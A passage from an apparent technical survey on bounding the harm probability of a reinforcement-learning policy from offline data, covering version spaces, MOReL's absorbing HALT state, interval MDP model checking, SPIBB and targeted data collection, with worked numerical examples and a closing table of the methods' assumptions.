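With learned features, the verifier can't calculate Σ_ρ either, because Uehara and Sun's coverage measure uses the unknown φ*.

The verifier can observe the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the policy's value. When the features are known, the linear error bars provide both bounds, and the verifier does not need to know C_π. For a more general model class, the verifier can use a version space, the set of candidate models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. Jiang and Xie describe choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value over this set. To certify a fixed policy, a verifier would find the lowest and highest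 harm probabilities over the same set.

The earlier likelihood argument determines which models to keep. If the class contains the true model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model's average log-likelihood is within 2·log(|M|/δ)/n of the best. In the example with a million transitions and log(|M|/δ) ≈ 105, the verifier keeps every model whose total log-likelihood is within 210 of the best. The resulting interval is valid even if coverage is poor, but it may be very wide in that case because the remaining models can disagree wherever data are missing.

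This works only if the search finds the true extremes. If the optimiser misses the most harmful plausible model, the upper bound it returns is too low.

A narrow interval is also only as reliable as the model class. A class with a single model always gives an interval of zero width, even if that model is wrong. A wide interval may come from missing coverage, too few records or loose constants. With known features, the verifier can separate these causes by recalculating the error bars as if the dataset were much larger with the same proportions. If a root stays well above zero, as it does at v, the cause is missing coverage.

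### Counting every exit as harm

A verifier can sometimes certify a policy by assuming the worst about the uncovered region, without learning anything about it. Suppose that, with probability at least 95%, the total variation distance between P̂ and P* is at most ε simultaneously at every pair in some covered set. The verifier runs the policy in the learned model, stops a run as soon as the policy chooses an uncovered pair, and counts that run as harmful.

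Applying the same rule to the true system can only raise its probability of harm. The true and learned systems now differ only at covered pairs, so by the simulation lemma their values differ by at most ε per step. Hence

probability of harm ≤ modelled probability of leaving + modelled probability of harm before leaving + Hε.

If H = 20 and ε = 0.001, and the modelled probabilities are 1% for leaving and 0.5% for harm before leaving, the bound is 1% + 0.5% + 2% = 3.5%.

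The 2% allows for errors in both modelled probabilities. More data about covered pairs would reduce it, but the bound can't fall below 1.5% unless the modelled probabilities also change. To show that harm is below 1%, the verifier would need a policy that leaves the covered set less often, a larger covered set, or evidence about what happens outside it.

A smaller ε shrinks the covered set. If halving ε raises the modelled probability of leaving to 1.4%, the bound in the example falls to 2.9%. The verifier can try several values of ε on the same data, provided the error bars hold for all pairs at once.

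A more flexible version gives each pair its own error bar ε_h(s, a), set to 1 where the data reveal nothing. The upper bound then comes from working backwards with

U_h(s, a) = min(1, Ê[U_{h+1}(s')] + ε_h(s, a)).

Here Ê averages over next states in the learned model. U_{h+1}(s') is 1 if s' is unsafe; otherwise it is the average of U_{h+1} over the policy's actions at s'.

These bounds need a limit on the error at each state-action pair. An average error of 0.001 on the data isn't enough, because the model could be completely wrong at a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, and the policy might visit that pair at every step.

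Counting can bound the error for individual pairs, but it needs many observations. For 1,000 pairs with two possible next states each, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 5.3 million observations of every pair to guarantee ε = 0.001 with 95% confidence. Linear regression with known features can share data between pairs. The verifier can't use maximum likelihood to determine which pairs belong in the covered set, but can use the clipped occupancies described earlier to work with average errors.

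### An absorbing state for unknown pairs

Kidambi and colleagues use the same idea to choose policies. Their algorithm, MOReL, adds a state called HALT to the learned model. Every unknown state-action pair leads to HALT, where the run stays forever and receives the worst possible reward, −R_max, at every step. A pair counts as known only if the learner can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is at most α, so the model may also be accurate at unknown pairs.

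They prove that the value of any policy in this modified model exceeds its true value by at most 2γR_max·α/(1 − γ)², plus a term for errors in the starting distribution. The guarantee holds whatever happens in the unknown region and however often the policy exits into it, though frequent exits make the modified value lower and less informative. For harm probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, the corresponding margin is γα/(1 − γ), or about 10 percentage points when γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001.

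Whether the bound is valid depends on the reward in the absorbing state. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the run ends at uncovered pairs and earns nothing more. This is cautious if rewards are never negative. But if the reward is the harm indicator, giving zero reward after an exit treats every exit as safe. In the 20-step example, a verifier would get 2.5% instead of 3.5%, and the lower figure isn't a valid bound.

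The practical version of MOReL replaces the guarantee with a heuristic. Kidambi and colleagues train four neural networks and call a state-action pair unknown if the largest disagreement between the networks exceeds a tuned threshold. In tests on four simulated robots, the policy's value in the modified model stayed close to its true value and never substantially exceeded it. These results are encouraging for those tasks, but the theorem doesn't apply to the tested system because nothing links the disagreement threshold to α.

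Cautious methods also still need good data. On the HalfCheetah robot, MOReL's policy scored about 6,000 with data from a partly trained policy, but about 2,700 with the same amount of data from random behaviour. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a performance guarantee for a variant of MOReL that learns the reward as well as the transitions and uses a set of known pairs that is easier to construct.

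### Intervals for every transition

Statistical model checking is a branch of formal verification that works from samples of a system. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) studies how to estimate every transition probability in an MDP for this purpose. The verifier puts a confidence interval around each probability and considers every transition model that fits inside the intervals. It then works backwards, choosing the most harmful transition probabilities at each state-action pair to get an upper bound on the policy's harm probability, and the least harmful to get a lower bound.

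For a state-action pair that never occurs in the data, each interval runs from 0 to 1. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) starts with bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability of reaching a target from any non-target state, and only data can tighten them.

Knowing which states can follow an untested pair can narrow the bounds on the probability of later harm. Suppose an untested valve setting can lead to only two states. If the probability of later harm is between 0.5% and 1% from one and between 2% and 3% from the other, then it is between 0.5% and 3% after using the setting. Without knowing the possible next states, the interval is 0 to 100%. Because the method doesn't use features, it can't transfer evidence from recorded pairs to untested ones as the linear model does, but it also doesn't depend on a linearity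 assumption that might be false.

If the first certificate is too weak, a verifier may collect more data and try again. Kueffner and colleagues show that many published procedures do this incorrectly. These procedures compute an ordinary confidence interval, stop if it is precise enough, and otherwise gather more samples and repeat. Each interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but repeated checks add more chances of error. With ten evenly spaced checks, for example, at least one ordinary 95% interval misses the true value in about 19% of cases.

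Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, which are valid at every sample size at once. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. A verifier who analyses a fixed dataset only once can use ordinary confidence intervals, adjusted for the number of transitions.

### Falling back to the behaviour policy

The behaviour policy is the only policy whose rate of harm can be measured directly from the recorded runs. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, use it wherever the data are thin. Under their method, SPIBB, if a state-action pair has been observed fewer than a set number of times, N, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the behaviour policy. It can move the remaining probability in that state to whichever well-recorded action looks best.

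Suppose the behaviour policy takes three actions in some state with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the 5% action has too few records. The new policy must still take that action 5% of the time, but it can assign the other 95% to the better of the first two.

Laroche and colleagues test a variant that can drop the rare action altogether. It performed better and more safely in most of their experiments, but it loses the theoretical guarantee, because a rarely used action may be what prevents accidents, as with emergency braking.

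The guarantee is that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the behaviour policy by at most a tolerance that shrinks like 1/√N. The verifier can turn this relative guarantee into an absolute bound on harm by adding the tolerance to an upper confidence limit on the behaviour policy's harm rate. If 20 of 10,000 independent runs of the behaviour policy ended in harm, the 95% upper limit is about 0.3%. With a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points, the new policy's harm probability would be at most about 0.8%.

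The theorem requires a very large N to prove a small tolerance on harm. With 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and 95% confidence, N must be about 3.3 billion for a tolerance of one percentage point. The model's estimate of the new policy's improvement over the old one can be subtracted from the tolerance, which lowers the required N. The method also requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities and a finite set of states.

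### Collecting the missing data

With known features, the matrix Λ from the error bars shows which directions need data. In the three-mode example, 100 transitions from w would raise the entry for the missing mode from 1 to 101 and lower the root at w from 1 to 0.10. Each transition from v would add only 0.05² to that entry, because v's weight on the missing mode is 0.05, so it would take 400 transitions from v to match one from w.

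Sampling w can give a more precise estimate of the harm at v than sampling v itself. If the missing mode causes harm 40% of the time, we can estimate the harm at v from 100 trials at w with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, mostly from uncertainty about mode 2. With 100 trials at v, the standard error would be about 2 points.

However, the trials at w would cause harm about 40 times, compared with about four times at v. Unless the verifier has a simulator or a protected test site, the most informative experiment may cause the very harm the safety case is meant to prevent.

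When the features are unknown, the verifier doesn't know which directions are missing from the data. It can instead find two models in the version space that disagree about the policy's harm probability, then collect data where their predictions differ. The new data will favour one of these models over the other, which the existing data could not do.

New data may also come from a system that has changed since the old data were collected. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) studies this case for transition models of the form P(s' | s, a) = θ·φ(s' | s, a), where φ is known and the same vector θ applies to every state-action pair. The algorithm keeps one estimate of θ from the new data alone and another from both datasets, and uses whichever is more reliable. If the old data are uninformative, its performance guarantee matches that of learning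 from the new data alone.

Zhang and Sinclair's algorithm needs a known limit Δ on how far θ has changed. They measure coverage by τ, which is based on the smallest eigenvalue of the old data's feature matrix. A given change does more damage when coverage is poor, and they find that when τ is small, the old data help only if Δ/τ is small enough. The algorithm is designed to earn high rewards while it gathers data, so it may never explore a direction that a verifier needs to check.

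### What each method assumes

All these methods assume that the system's transition probabilities have not changed since the data were collected, except where a method allows for a known amount of change. They also assume that the recorded state contains everything needed to predict the next state. The table lists their further assumptions.

| Method | What it can certify | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
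| Known linear features | an interval for each pair | transitions are linear in φ at every pair, including unrecorded ones |
| Matrix estimation | a policy's value, with an error bound | value tables have low rank, and the discrepancy is known and small |
| Version space | an interval for any policy | the class contains the true model, and the search finds the extremes |
| Counting exits as harm, or MOReL | an upper bound on harm, or a lower bound on value | error limits hold at every covered pair at once |
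| Interval models | an interval for any policy | states are finite; for unlimited horizons, possible transitions or their minimum probability are known |
| SPIBB | harm at most a tolerance above the behaviour policy's | states are finite, the behaviour policy is known, and well-recorded pairs have enough observations |
| Targeted data collection | a narrower interval from another method | someone can safely sample the missing pairs, and the confidence limits allow for repeated checks |
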